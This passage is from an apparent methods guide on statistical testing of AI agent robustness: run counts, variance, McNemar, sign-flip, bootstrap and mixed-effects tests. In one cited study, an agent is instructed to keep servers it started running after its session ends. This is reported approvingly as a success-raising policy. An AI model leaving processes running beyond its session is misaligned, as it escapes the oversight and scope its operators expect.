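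### The run-count table

Bjarnason and colleagues published a table of the runs needed for 80% power on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the table, a run is one pass over all 500 tasks. The columns use the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their twelve configurations.

| True difference | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
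| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs required. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 15 runs if the power is raised from 80% to 95%, or 14 if the significance threshold is tightened from 5% to 1% instead.

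The formula behind the table is $n = 2(2.80\,\sigma/\Delta)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single pass. It matches the fixed-task formula above because $2\sigma^2$ equals $W/N$ when both arms are equally noisy. It assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed and that $\sigma$ is known. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a test for normality, but with ten scores each, the test could detect only large departures. The table's entries of 1 and 2 depend heavily on knowing $\sigma$. If a tester had to estimate $\sigma$ from two scores per arm, the difference would have to exceed 4.30 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant.

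Many robustness tests use far fewer than 500 tasks. On 50 tasks, the standard deviation rises from 1.5 points to $1.5\sqrt{10}$, or about 4.7, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 15 runs per arm. This assumes that the 50 tasks have the same mix of stable and unstable tasks as the 500. If the agent instead solved each of the 50 tasks about half the time, the standard deviation would be 7.1 points and the test would need 32 runs per arm.

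The total number of runs needed hardly changes with the size of the task set. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 700 runs per arm for either 50 tasks or 500, before rounding up to whole passes over the task set.

Some benchmarks are noisier than others. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studied methods that automatically rewrite an agent's scaffold. Detecting a 3.4-point gap between two of these methods requires 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. The rewriting adds its own randomness, so a test of a fixed agent should need fewer runs. But because the counts vary nearly fivefold across benchmarks, a run count from one shouldn't be reused on another.

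### When the score alone gives the wrong variance

A common shortcut computes the variance of the score from one pass over $N$ tasks as $\mu(1-\mu)/N$, where $\mu$ is the overall success rate. This treats every task as equally likely to succeed, which overstates the noise for a fixed set of tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent ran 128 tasks eight times. It failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time and had mixed results on 35. The variance within tasks was 34% of the shortcut's variance, so with four runs per task, the standard deviation of the agent's score was 1.01 points, compared with 1.75 points by the shortcut.

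In the running example, the shortcut would put $W$ at 0.488 instead of 0.191 and require more than two and a half times as many runs. For a new-task claim about a single score, the same shortcut understates the uncertainty. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) divides $\mu(1-\mu)$ by the total number of runs, which treats ten runs of one task as if they were ten different tasks. Adding runs of the same tasks therefore shrinks the interval towards zero, although the uncertainty about which tasks were sampled remains.

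### More tasks or more repeats

For a claim about new tasks, the best design with a fixed total number of runs uses as many tasks as possible. When $NK$ is fixed, the run term of the variance is constant, and only the task term depends on how the runs are divided among tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues compare 100 tasks with four runs each to 10 tasks with 40 runs each. When differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as repeated runs, the 100-task design has a 68% lower standard error.

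That ratio applies to a single score. For the effect in the running example, $B$ is about 3% of $W$, and the larger set would lower the standard error by 28%. More tasks are still better, but running each task only a few times matters less than it does for a leaderboard.

New tasks may also cost more than repeats, since someone has to write each one and check that it remains solvable under the perturbation. *Power contours*, a method from experimental psychology, handles the same choice between recruiting more participants and giving each more trials. *Power contours* (2019) plots all the combinations that reach the same power and can then pick the cheapest, given a recruitment cost expressed in trials. If preparing a task costs as much as $c$ runs, the variance formula gives the best number of runs per arm as

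$$K = \sqrt{\frac{cW}{2B}}$$

In the running example, this is about 4 if a new task takes as many resources as one run, and about 13 if it takes as many as ten. The formula should serve only as a rough guide because small pilots give poor estimates of $B$, and *Power contours* itself advises caution in using a single optimum.

### Perturbations with many versions

"Clumsy English" is a category with many possible wordings. Let $\delta_i$ be the effect of the category on task $i$, averaged over all wordings, and let $w_{iv}$ be the amount by which wording $v$ differs from that average. The success probability under one wording is

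$$p_{iv} = p_{i0} + \delta_i + w_{iv}$$

If the tester writes one paraphrase of the refund request, the tester can estimate only the sum $\delta_i + w_{i1}$. A thousand runs would measure this sum very precisely but wouldn't show whether the agent failed because the English was clumsy or because that paraphrase contained an ambiguous phrase. With two paraphrases, subtracting one's effect from the other's cancels $\delta_i$ and leaves $w_{i1} - w_{i2}$. Across tasks, this difference has variance $2\tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance between wordings of the same task.

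With $M$ independently written paraphrases per task, the choice of wording adds $\tau^2/(NM)$ to the variance of the average effect. Suppose that, on the middle tasks of the running example, half of all clumsy wordings have no effect and the other half lower the success probability to 0.20, which gives the same average of 0.35. Five perturbed runs of a single paraphrase per task give a standard error of 2.1 points, and one run of each of five paraphrases gives 2.0. Both designs use the same number of runs, so it is better to use an extra perturbed run on a new wording. The tester still needs to run some paraphrases twice to distinguish differences between wordings from run-to-run randomness.

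The error is more serious when all tasks share one version, such as a sentence added to every request, because a quirk of that sentence shifts the results on every task in the same direction. The variance from wording is then $\omega^2/M$, where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the average effect across versions, and adding tasks doesn't reduce it.

Suppose a category has no effect on average, but the effects of individual sentences on the score have a standard deviation of 3 points. A test with one sentence, 100 tasks and five runs per arm would falsely detect a category effect about 28% of the time. With fifty runs per arm, the rate would rise to 69%, because the test would measure that sentence's own effect more precisely. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) describes the same problem in psychology, where the false positive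 rate can approach 100% as the number of participants grows. It recommends treating the chosen words or pictures as a sample of those the researcher could have used.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) separates the effect of a type of instruction from the effect of its wording. It tested instructions such as requests for deep thinking or several approaches, with four paraphrases of each instruction, control texts of matching length and three repetitions. All four paraphrases of each of three instructions made every tested model reason more, while reasoning with the control texts stayed between 0.96 and 1.05 times the usual amount. The increase therefore came from the instructions and not from one particular wording. The paraphrase test had only six tasks and this result concerns the amount of reasoning, so it doesn't show how many paraphrases a test of success rates needs.

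### Planning a test

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example of what can happen when the number of tasks and runs isn't planned. On five tasks, one configuration of an agent led another by 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three reruns of each configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task fell to zero.

Planning starts with the smallest effect that would change a decision. The online shop might decide that five extra failures per hundred refund requests would justify retraining the agent, so its target is 5 percentage points. Writing the target down before the test keeps the shop from changing it to fit the observed gap.

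The tester then estimates $W$ with a pilot that runs each of the 100 tasks twice in each arm, for a total of 400 runs. The tester estimates each arm's run-to-run variance as half the share of tasks on which its two runs disagree. If the clean runs disagree on 20 tasks and the perturbed runs on 18, the estimated variances are 0.10 and 0.09, and $W$ is their sum, 0.19. The pilot must cover both arms because a perturbation can make stable tasks unstable.

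*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats a recommendation from reinforcement learning to make at least 20 pilot runs. That advice suits experiments where each run gives only one score. An agent test gives a result for every task, so a short pilot provides much more information. In the running example, two clean runs per task estimate the standard deviation of a pass to within about 8%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a similar result for 16 models on programming problems. Using a statistical model of how success probabilities vary, it predicted the share of problems solved in all five runs with an average error of 2.3 points from two runs and 1.5 points from three. Both errors are somewhat understated because the pilot runs were among the five.

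With $W = 0.19$ and a target of 5 points, the formula gives six runs per task in each arm. Adding one more run per task in each arm, to allow for error in the pilot, brings the total to 1,400 runs. If the shop can do only 800, it can solve the formula for the effect size instead, and the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is 6.1 points. The shop then knows before starting that the test may miss a 5-point effect.

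A tester who already has many runs per task can check the plan by subsampling. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* repeatedly draws smaller sets from up to 40 recorded runs per task and plots how the uncertainty changes with the number of runs. The curve flattens where differences between tasks account for most of the uncertainty. The paper also warns that intervals based on the normal distribution can be too narrow for small task sets.

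Comparing many perturbations requires more runs because each test must meet a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare overall. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which compares agents in pairs, multiplies the standard error by 2.80 for a single comparison and by 4.26 for the strictest of its 78 corrected comparisons. Detecting the same difference under that strictest threshold takes 2.3 times as many runs. For twelve perturbations, a similar correction would require about 1.75 times as many runs as a single comparison.

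Given the variance formula, an evaluation should use every suitable task, give new perturbed runs new wordings, and add runs until the test reaches the planned size. The clean and perturbed arms should have equal numbers of runs if there is only one perturbation, but a clean arm shared by several perturbations should get more runs than each perturbed arm, according to the earlier rule for control arms.

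The plan should also include the stopping rule. A tester who checks for significance after each of five equal batches and stops at the first positive result has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs and test once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, two planned checks at a threshold of 2.9% each keep the overall rate at about 5%. Pilot runs can count towards the total as long as the tester used them only to estimate the variance and did not choose $K$ after looking at the gap.

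### Spending runs on unstable tasks

Repeating a task that always succeeds does not make the score more precise. In *AgentLens*, 16 of the 32 combinations were unstable. Over five runs, three of these passed once, five passed twice, four passed three times and four passed four times. If those pass rates were the true probabilities, putting every further run on the 16 unstable combinations would halve the variance for the same total number of runs.

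In theory, the best allocation is *Neyman allocation*, which gives each task a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its outcome, $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. But the success probabilities $p_i$ aren't known in advance, and five runs give only weak evidence that a task is stable. A task with a success probability of 0.9 passes all five runs 59% of the time, so some of the 15 combinations that always passed may be unstable too.

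When some tasks get more runs than others, they count for more in the overall share of successful runs. If each unstable combination in *AgentLens* got eight runs and each stable one got two, about 60% of runs would succeed, although the average over combinations is 72.5%. Unequal allocation can also distort a measured effect. In the running example, giving each middle task eight runs and every other task two would turn the 6-point loss into a 10.9-point loss. Averaging the runs within each task first and then averaging over tasks, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) does, corrects this by giving every task equal weight.

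Reusing the runs that determined the allocation adds another bias. Suppose the tester runs each task twice, stops if the results agree, and otherwise adds eight runs. For a middle task with a success probability of 0.50, the recorded rate still averages 0.50. But if the perturbation lowers that probability to 0.35, two early failures often end the measurement, and the recorded rate averages about 0.30. The measured loss on the middle tasks is then 20.5 points instead of 15, even if all tasks are weighted equally.

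*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias. Its method gives every task the same number of pilot runs and at least one fresh run afterwards. It calculates one score from the pilot runs and another from the fresh runs, then combines them with a weight fixed before the evaluation. It pools the pilot results of all tasks to decide where the fresh runs go, so a task with two successes in two pilot runs still has a nonzero estimated variance.

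Shen and colleagues tested the method on 107 combinations of benchmark and model. Compared with equal allocation, it reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% at eight runs per task and 33.6% at 64. Allocating runs with perfect knowledge of the probabilities would have reduced it by about 60%. The benchmarks consisted of questions and programming problems, not tasks for agents that use tools. Still, the method is unlikely to reduce the variance much in a test with five runs per arm, and equal allocation is simpler to run and explain.

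Unequal allocation is more attractive when a perturbation has many versions. *Position* (2025) proposes a similar two-step procedure that samples several perturbations of every question, then spends the remaining budget on the questions whose results vary most between perturbations. In a robustness test, the allocation should use pilots from both arms, because a refund task would look stable in a pilot of the clean arm alone even if clumsy English made it fail half the time.

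### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of success probabilities between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average run-to-run variance. An ICC of 1 means that each task gives the same result on every run, and an ICC of 0 means that all tasks have the same success probability. In the clean arm of the running example, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.14$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.10$, so the ICC is 0.58.

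Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question and found ICC values between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. They report that the ICC estimate stabilizes after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and needs at least 32 on complex reasoning. These run counts are sometimes right for a robustness test and sometimes far too low or too high, because the stability of an ICC estimate does not depend on the size of the effect the tester wants to detect.

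A low ICC doesn't always mean a noisy score either. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.63. For pass-or-fail tasks, the run-to-run variance is approximately $(1-\mathrm{ICC})\,\mu(1-\mu)$, which gives 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.092 for GPT-5. Over the 26 questions at that level, the score from a single pass would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless call GPT-4o's results unreliable and GPT-5's more consistent.

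The ICC also changes with the mix of tasks. Adding 100 impossible tasks to the running example would raise it from 0.58 to 0.76 without making the agent more consistent on any of the original tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) identifies a related problem in its analysis of how much variance lies between groups of repeated runs on the same task. Pooling raw scores from several tasks would count differences in difficulty as differences between groups and raise the result above the value for any single task. A published ICC can't replace the run-to-run variance, but it can help with planning because that variance can be calculated from the ICC and the accuracy.

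### Extra-binomial variation

The variance formula assumes that runs of a task are independent and have the same success probability. *Extra-binomial variation*, or overdispersion, means that results vary more than this assumption allows. If an overloaded server makes the refund agent time out more often one afternoon, that afternoon's runs are likely to fail together, so five of them provide less information than five runs on different days.

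The *beta-binomial* model represents this by drawing a new success probability for each group of runs from a distribution around the task's average. If two runs in a group have correlation $\rho$, the mean of $K$ runs has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the mean of five runs has 1.2 times the variance it would have if the runs were independent, and the mean of twenty has almost twice the variance. In the running example, this correlation would reduce the power of five runs per arm from 87% to 80%. However many runs the tester adds to the same group, the variance of the mean never falls below $\rho\,p(1-p)$.

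Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that a beta-binomial model fitted results on AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon much better than a binomial one. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also found that a beta-binomial model fitted better.

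This evidence doesn't prove that runs of the same task depend on each other. Both studies use a Rasch model, which predicts each success probability from one number for the agent's ability and one for the task's difficulty. If an agent is unusually good at a particular task, its chance of passing is higher than predicted on every run, which shows up as overdispersion even if the runs are independent. A robustness test that estimates the effect separately for each task already allows for such strengths.

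To find real dependence, the tester has to spread runs over several sessions and check whether results agree more within a session than between sessions. The two sessions in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* gave 103 and 97 successes out of 512 runs each. That difference is 0.8 of the standard deviation expected from independent runs, so there is no sign of extra variation, although it could easily go undetected with only two sessions. If there is dependence, adding sessions helps more than adding runs within a session.

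### Repeating only the baseline

Some studies save money by repeating only the unmodified condition and assuming that the other conditions are equally noisy. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, where they tested three changes to each of eight baselines to make coding agents cheaper. Running everything three times would have cost about $7,500, so they ran all the baselines and nine of the changed versions three times, and the other fifteen once.

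If $s$ is the standard deviation of the three baseline scores and $R$ is the number of runs of the changed version, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{1/R+1/3}$. Hu and colleagues call an effect robust if it is at least 1.645 standard errors. With a single run of the changed version, that threshold is $1.90\,s$.

The threshold's weakness is that it treats $s$ as known, although Hu and colleagues calculate that a standard deviation from three runs is itself uncertain by about 52%. Allowing for that uncertainty would raise the one-sided threshold from $1.90\,s$ to $3.37\,s$. Because the rule accepts changes in either direction, the $1.90\,s$ threshold would label a change "robust" about 24% of the time when it had no effect. For Claude Code on 200 tasks, the baseline scores were 74.0%, 75.5% and 75.5%, which may have been close together by chance. They gave a threshold of only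 1.65 points, or little more than three tasks.

Their main findings concern cost, where many effects were large. The single-run effects that passed the rule also passed when $s$ was multiplied by 1.5. This check is useful, but the uncertainty in $s$ requires a slightly larger factor, 1.77.

Hu and colleagues tested the assumption of equal noise on the nine versions they had run three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.17 and 1.33 times the baseline's. The standard deviation of cost was at most 1.38 times the baseline's in all but one version. In that version it was 2.39 times the baseline's, and they used the version's own standard deviation. With three runs each of the version and the baseline, these ratios are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in noise.

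The assumption is riskier for perturbations, which may make an agent inconsistent on tasks it used to solve every time. Suppose a perturbation lowered the success probability to 0.5 on 20 of the always-solved tasks in the running example and changed nothing else. The run-to-run variance would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, which would raise the standard deviation of a pass by 22%.

Repeating only the clean arm also limits the power. In the running example, three clean passes and one perturbed pass give 40% power to detect the 6-point drop, while splitting the same four passes evenly between the arms gives 49%. Even with unlimited clean passes, a single perturbed pass would give only 51%.

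The approach is still an efficient way to screen many perturbations for large effects, because they all share the repeated clean runs. The tester should calculate the noise from the variation within tasks instead of from three total scores, which is far more precise and requires no extra runs. A perturbation that looks harmful in the screening then needs new runs, both clean and perturbed, because a gap selected for its size is probably partly due to chance.

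## Testing the difference between clean and perturbed runs

The tester has a pass or fail grade for every run of every task in both arms. The tester uses these grades to estimate the perturbation's effect and check whether chance alone could have produced the estimate.

### One difference per task

For each task, the tester subtracts the success rate in the clean runs from the rate in the perturbed runs. If the refund agent succeeds in four of five clean runs and two of five perturbed runs, that task's difference $d_i$ is −0.4. The estimated effect is the mean of the differences over all $N$ tasks, and its standard error is

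$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences across tasks. Miller recommends this paired standard error for comparing two models on the same questions. It contains both the run term and the task term of the variance, so it suits a new-task claim. A fixed-task claim needs only the run term, which the tester can estimate from the variation within each task. In the running example with five runs per arm, the two standard errors are 2.1 and 2.0 points.

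Counting every run as a separate task gives a standard error that is too small for a claim about new tasks. The table shows how often a test at the 5% threshold would wrongly report an effect for the perturbation that made ten tasks impossible and guaranteed success on ten others, if its average effect in the wider population of tasks were zero.

| Runs per task in each arm | Correct standard error | Standard error if each run counts as a task | False positives |
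|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 6.3 points | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9 points | 2.8 points | 26% |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 0.9 points | 70% |

Ignoring that runs are repeated on the same tasks matters little in the running example, because the effect varies little between tasks, but it matters more for a single score. *evalci* (2026), a description of a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that accounting for repeated answers can more than triple the standard error. In the clean arm of the running example, the standard error more than triples from about 15 runs per task.

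The five-task comparison in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* shows the correct procedure on real data: average the three repeats of each task, leaving one difference per task. The mean of the five differences was 2.41 standard errors, below the 2.776 needed for significance with five observations. If the repeats of each task had agreed exactly, treating all 15 repeats as separate observations would have raised 2.41 to about 4.5, making a negligible lead look highly significant.

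### One run per arm: McNemar's test

With one run per task in each arm, each task's difference is −1, 0 or +1. *McNemar's test* uses only the tasks whose outcome flips between arms. In the running example, an average of 13 tasks are lost and 7 are gained.

If the perturbation has no effect, task $i$ has the same success probability $p_i$ in both arms. The agent passes the clean run and fails the perturbed one (a loss) with probability $p_i(1-p_i)$, and does the reverse (a gain) with the same probability. A flip is therefore equally likely to be a loss or a gain, whatever the value of $p_i$, and 20 flips behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at least 13 losses is 13.2%. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.26, so chance could easily produce 13 losses and 7 gains. With 20 flips, the split must be at least 15 to 5 to be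 significant at the 5% level.

McNemar's test allows for run-to-run randomness when it tests for no effect, even with a single run per arm. But one run per arm isn't enough to identify which tasks the perturbation affected. A clean rerun would lose 10 tasks on average, so only about 3 of the 13 losses are due to the perturbation. The test also misses a perturbation whose gains match its losses.

In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to compare coding agents with and without an automatic diagnosis of each bug, which described how the failing program run differed from runs that worked. Five agents, each with two models, attempted 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite under both conditions. Smytzek and colleagues warn that the test "treats each outcome as fixed" and so doesn't show how much a repeated run would differ.

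This is too pessimistic if the flips are independent, because the coin-toss calculation already accounts for chance flips. The flips also give a standard error for the effect, which is 4.4 points with 13 losses and 7 gains on 100 tasks. The 95% interval therefore runs from −14.7 to +2.7 points.

The caveat does hold when one random event affects many tasks at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych in which up to 26% of comparisons between identical systems were significant at the 5% threshold. The systems were models trained repeatedly from different random starting points, and one lucky training run improves many answers together. In an agent test, a slow server during one arm could similarly change many results, and McNemar's test could not distinguish this from an effect of the perturbation.

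Repeated passes can reveal disturbances that affect many issues in the same pass. When Smytzek and colleagues repeated their runs with the model Qwen3.5, two runs of the same setup disagreed on 16 to 73 of the 300 issues, but their totals never differed by more than 7. If outcomes flipped independently, the totals would typically differ by about the square root of the number of disagreements, which is 4 for 16 disagreements and 8.5 for 73. The repeated runs therefore show no sign of a shared disturbance.

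Their main results would also be very unlikely by chance alone. The least significant of the ten comparisons had 31 issues gained and 6 lost, giving a p-value of about 0.00004.

When tasks share a source, they have to be grouped by source to support claims about new sources. Two projects, Django and SymPy, supplied 191 of the 300 issues, so the issues are weak evidence about other software projects, and a claim about new projects has to use the project as the unit of analysis. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of solved issues rose in all 12 projects. By chance, all 12 would move in the same direction only about once in 2,000 tests.

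### Repeated runs: the sign-flip test

With several runs per arm, the differences can be fractional, and the tester can use a *sign-flip permutation test*. If the perturbation has no effect, the labels "clean" and "perturbed" are interchangeable on each task, and swapping them reverses the sign of $d_i$. The tester reverses the sign of $d_i$ for a random selection of tasks, computes the mean difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. With one run per arm, this procedure gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

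If the agent in the running example loses exactly the expected 6 points, the sign-flip test gives a p-value of about 0.006 with five runs per arm, compared with 0.26 with one.

The test requires that, when the perturbation has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative by the same amount. This can fail when the perturbation affects individual tasks but its average effect is zero. For example, if it makes a few tasks impossible and slightly improves many others, the differences are not symmetric around zero, and the false positive rate may not be 5% when the evaluation has a small number of tasks.

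Small task sets also limit how low the p-value can go. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tested "runtime policies", short instructions that the scaffold inserts when an agent reaches a state that has previously led to failure. One policy was to make sure that any server the agent had started would keep running after its session ended. On seven tasks with three runs per arm, it raised successful runs from 7 to 19 out of 21 for a model the paper calls Sol. Five tasks improved and two stayed the same. Five nonzero differences have only 32 possible sign patterns, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.063, however large the improvements are.

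A tester who needs a claim about only the tasks tested can instead shuffle the individual runs within each task. For Sol, each task has six runs, and the shuffle randomly assigns three to each arm. In the actual results, the policy arm had the most successes possible on every task, given the task's total. A random shuffle would produce a result this extreme, in either direction, about once in 40,000 tries. So there is very strong evidence that the policy helps on these seven tasks, but much weaker evidence that it would help on others. Shuffling runs requires the runs of a task to be independent, while the sign-flip test doesn't because it keeps all the runs in an arm together.

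### Resampling tasks: the bootstrap

A p-value doesn't show how large the effect might be, so the tester also needs an interval, which a *bootstrap over tasks* can provide. The software draws $N$ tasks at random with replacement from the $N$ tested tasks, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all its runs from both arms. The software computes the mean difference between the arms, repeats the process 10,000 times, and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the mean differences as the interval.

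*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. Clumsy rewordings of one refund request should be resampled together for the same reason.

When resampling tasks, the tester shouldn't also resample the runs within each drawn task, because the differences already contain run-to-run noise and resampling the runs would count it twice. For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, the tester keeps every task and resamples only the runs. With $K$ runs per arm, this understates the variance by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, so intervals from two runs per arm are about 29% too narrow unless the tester corrects for it.

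The bootstrap and the sign-flip test can disagree on small task sets. Agarwal and Jain's main experiment covered 14 tasks, with two runs per task in each arm. Its sham control interrupted the agent at the same moments as the real policies but gave generic advice. The real policies succeeded in 17 of 28 runs and the sham in 10, a difference of 25.0 percentage points. The 95% bootstrap interval was 7.1 to 46.4 points, which excludes zero, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.061.

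Agarwal and Jain explain that the two methods are used to answer different questions and can disagree in small samples. Both figures would result if five tasks improved, by a total of 3.5 successes per run of the set, and nine stayed the same. A bootstrap draw would then give a mean of zero only if it included none of the five improved tasks, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The sign-flip test calculates how often five changed tasks would all change in the same direction by chance, which is 6.25% of the time.

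The sign-flip result is safer to rely on here, because 14 tasks are too few for the bootstrap to represent a wider population. In a reinforcement-learning experiment cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, bootstrap tests with fewer than ten runs gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Agarwal and Jain, who founded a company that sells this kind of software, describe the effect as large but say that its interval is wide and the result isn't settled.

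*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable below a few hundred data points, and finds that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly. It recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods designed for small samples.

The weakness is easiest to see when an agent has no flips on 14 tasks, because both the normal formula and the bootstrap then give an interval from zero to zero. But if the perturbation caused a loss on 19% of tasks in the wider population, a sample of 14 would still contain no losses about one time in twenty. An exact binomial calculation therefore gives an upper limit of 19%.

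### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A *mixed-effects logistic regression* models the success probability of every run. Let $x$ be 0 for clean runs and 1 for perturbed runs. The model is

$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{1-p_i(x)} = \alpha + u_i + (\beta + v_i)\,x$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The term $u_i$ makes task $i$ easier or harder than average, $\beta$ is the typical effect of the perturbation, and $v_i$ is how much the effect on task $i$ differs from $\beta$. The model assumes that $u_i$ and $v_i$ follow normal distributions across tasks.

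This approach is useful for complicated designs because the tester can add terms for wordings and sessions, and the model can handle unequal numbers of runs. For a simple test with the same number of runs per task, analyzing the difference between clean and perturbed runs on each task requires fewer assumptions.

Leaving out $v_i$ is a common error. The model then treats the perturbation as equally harmful on every task, and the standard error of the estimated effect shrinks towards zero as more runs are added, just as it does when each run is counted as a separate task.

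Tasks that the agent always or never solves are harder to model because their log-odds are infinite. In the running example, they make up 60 of the 100 tasks. A normal distribution fits this mix of finite and infinite log-odds badly, so the estimate of $\beta$ may depend on how the software handles these tasks.

The model also measures effects in odds, not percentage points. A perturbation that lowers a task's success probability from 50% to 35% cuts the odds by almost half. The same proportional cut in odds lowers a 99% success probability by less than one point. To report the average effect in points, the tester has to calculate each task's predicted probability with and without the perturbation and average the differences.

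*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares a mixed-effects model with Miller's formula for groups of related questions. The model uses one pooled variance to describe how similar results are within groups, while Miller's formula sums the covariances in the data. If results are much more alike in some groups than in others, the pooled variance is only an approximation, and the paper suggests comparing the two methods as a check.

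### Changes in behaviour that leave the score alone

To detect a change in which tasks the agent completes, the tester can estimate how much more often a clean run and a perturbed run of the same task have different outcomes than two clean runs or two perturbed runs do. A permutation test shows whether this excess is larger than chance would produce. The software pools each task's clean and perturbed runs, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the excess.

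For the perturbation that swaps ten tasks each way, two runs per task in each arm are enough to detect the effect. The expected excess is 0.20, while the shuffled values have a standard deviation of about 0.04 around zero. The method does not help in the running example, because the expected excess of 0.009 is only a third of the standard deviation in that case.

The agent might also complete the same tasks differently. After a change to the shop's order records, for example, the refund agent might stop checking customers' identity and still pay every refund correctly. A grader that inspects only the final database would not detect the missing identity checks.

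Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for changes in what a model writes. They sample several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the perturbed one. They use an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which lets them score the similarity of any two answers.

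The method collects two sets of similarities, one between pairs of original answers and one between original and perturbed answers. It measures the distance between these sets, by default with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. To obtain a p-value, the software pools all the answers, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance each time.

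The shuffle has to apply to the answers, not to the similarity scores. Twenty answers per arm produce 190 similarities within the original arm and 400 between the arms, but these come from only 40 independent observations. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier account of the method, assumed that the similarity scores were exchangeable. The 2025 paper points out that this isn't guaranteed because the scores are correlated.

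The result also depends on the chosen distance measure. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues added "Act as a doctor" to a healthcare question, expecting little change. Jensen–Shannon divergence and two other measures showed no significant shift, but three versions of energy distance gave p-values below 0.001. The other three medical roles showed the same split. The choice of embedding model had a similar effect, with the shift for "doctor" not significant under one model and highly significant under three others.

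Rauba and colleagues describe the significance results as fairly consistent across distance measures, but the results for the medical roles differ between measures. The ranking of roles by size of shift is more stable, with "child" and "comedian" usually producing the largest shifts. A nonsignificant result therefore means only that the test did not detect a change with this distance measure and this number of answers. With enough answers, a sensitive measure would probably detect a shift from almost any added instruction.

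For agents, the tester should choose a measure that matters to the user before looking at the results. For example, whether the agent checked the customer's identity is easier to interpret than a distance between two transcripts. The test applies to one prompt at a time, so a claim about an agent needs results from many tasks, again with the task as the unit of analysis.

### Many perturbations

A tester who compares twelve harmless perturbations with clean runs, each at the 5% threshold, has a 46% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Across the 240 combinations of model, perturbation and benchmark in *AgentPerturb*, about 12 would look significant at that threshold even if no perturbation had any effect.

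The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0042 for twelve. *Holm's method* gives the same protection against false positives and can detect more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, and so on until one is too large. If the two smallest p-values are 0.0030 and 0.0044, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but both are under Holm. Both methods remain valid when all the perturbations share the same clean runs.

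In a screening test, where every suspicious result will get new runs anyway, the tester can instead use a less strict criterion and control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported effects.

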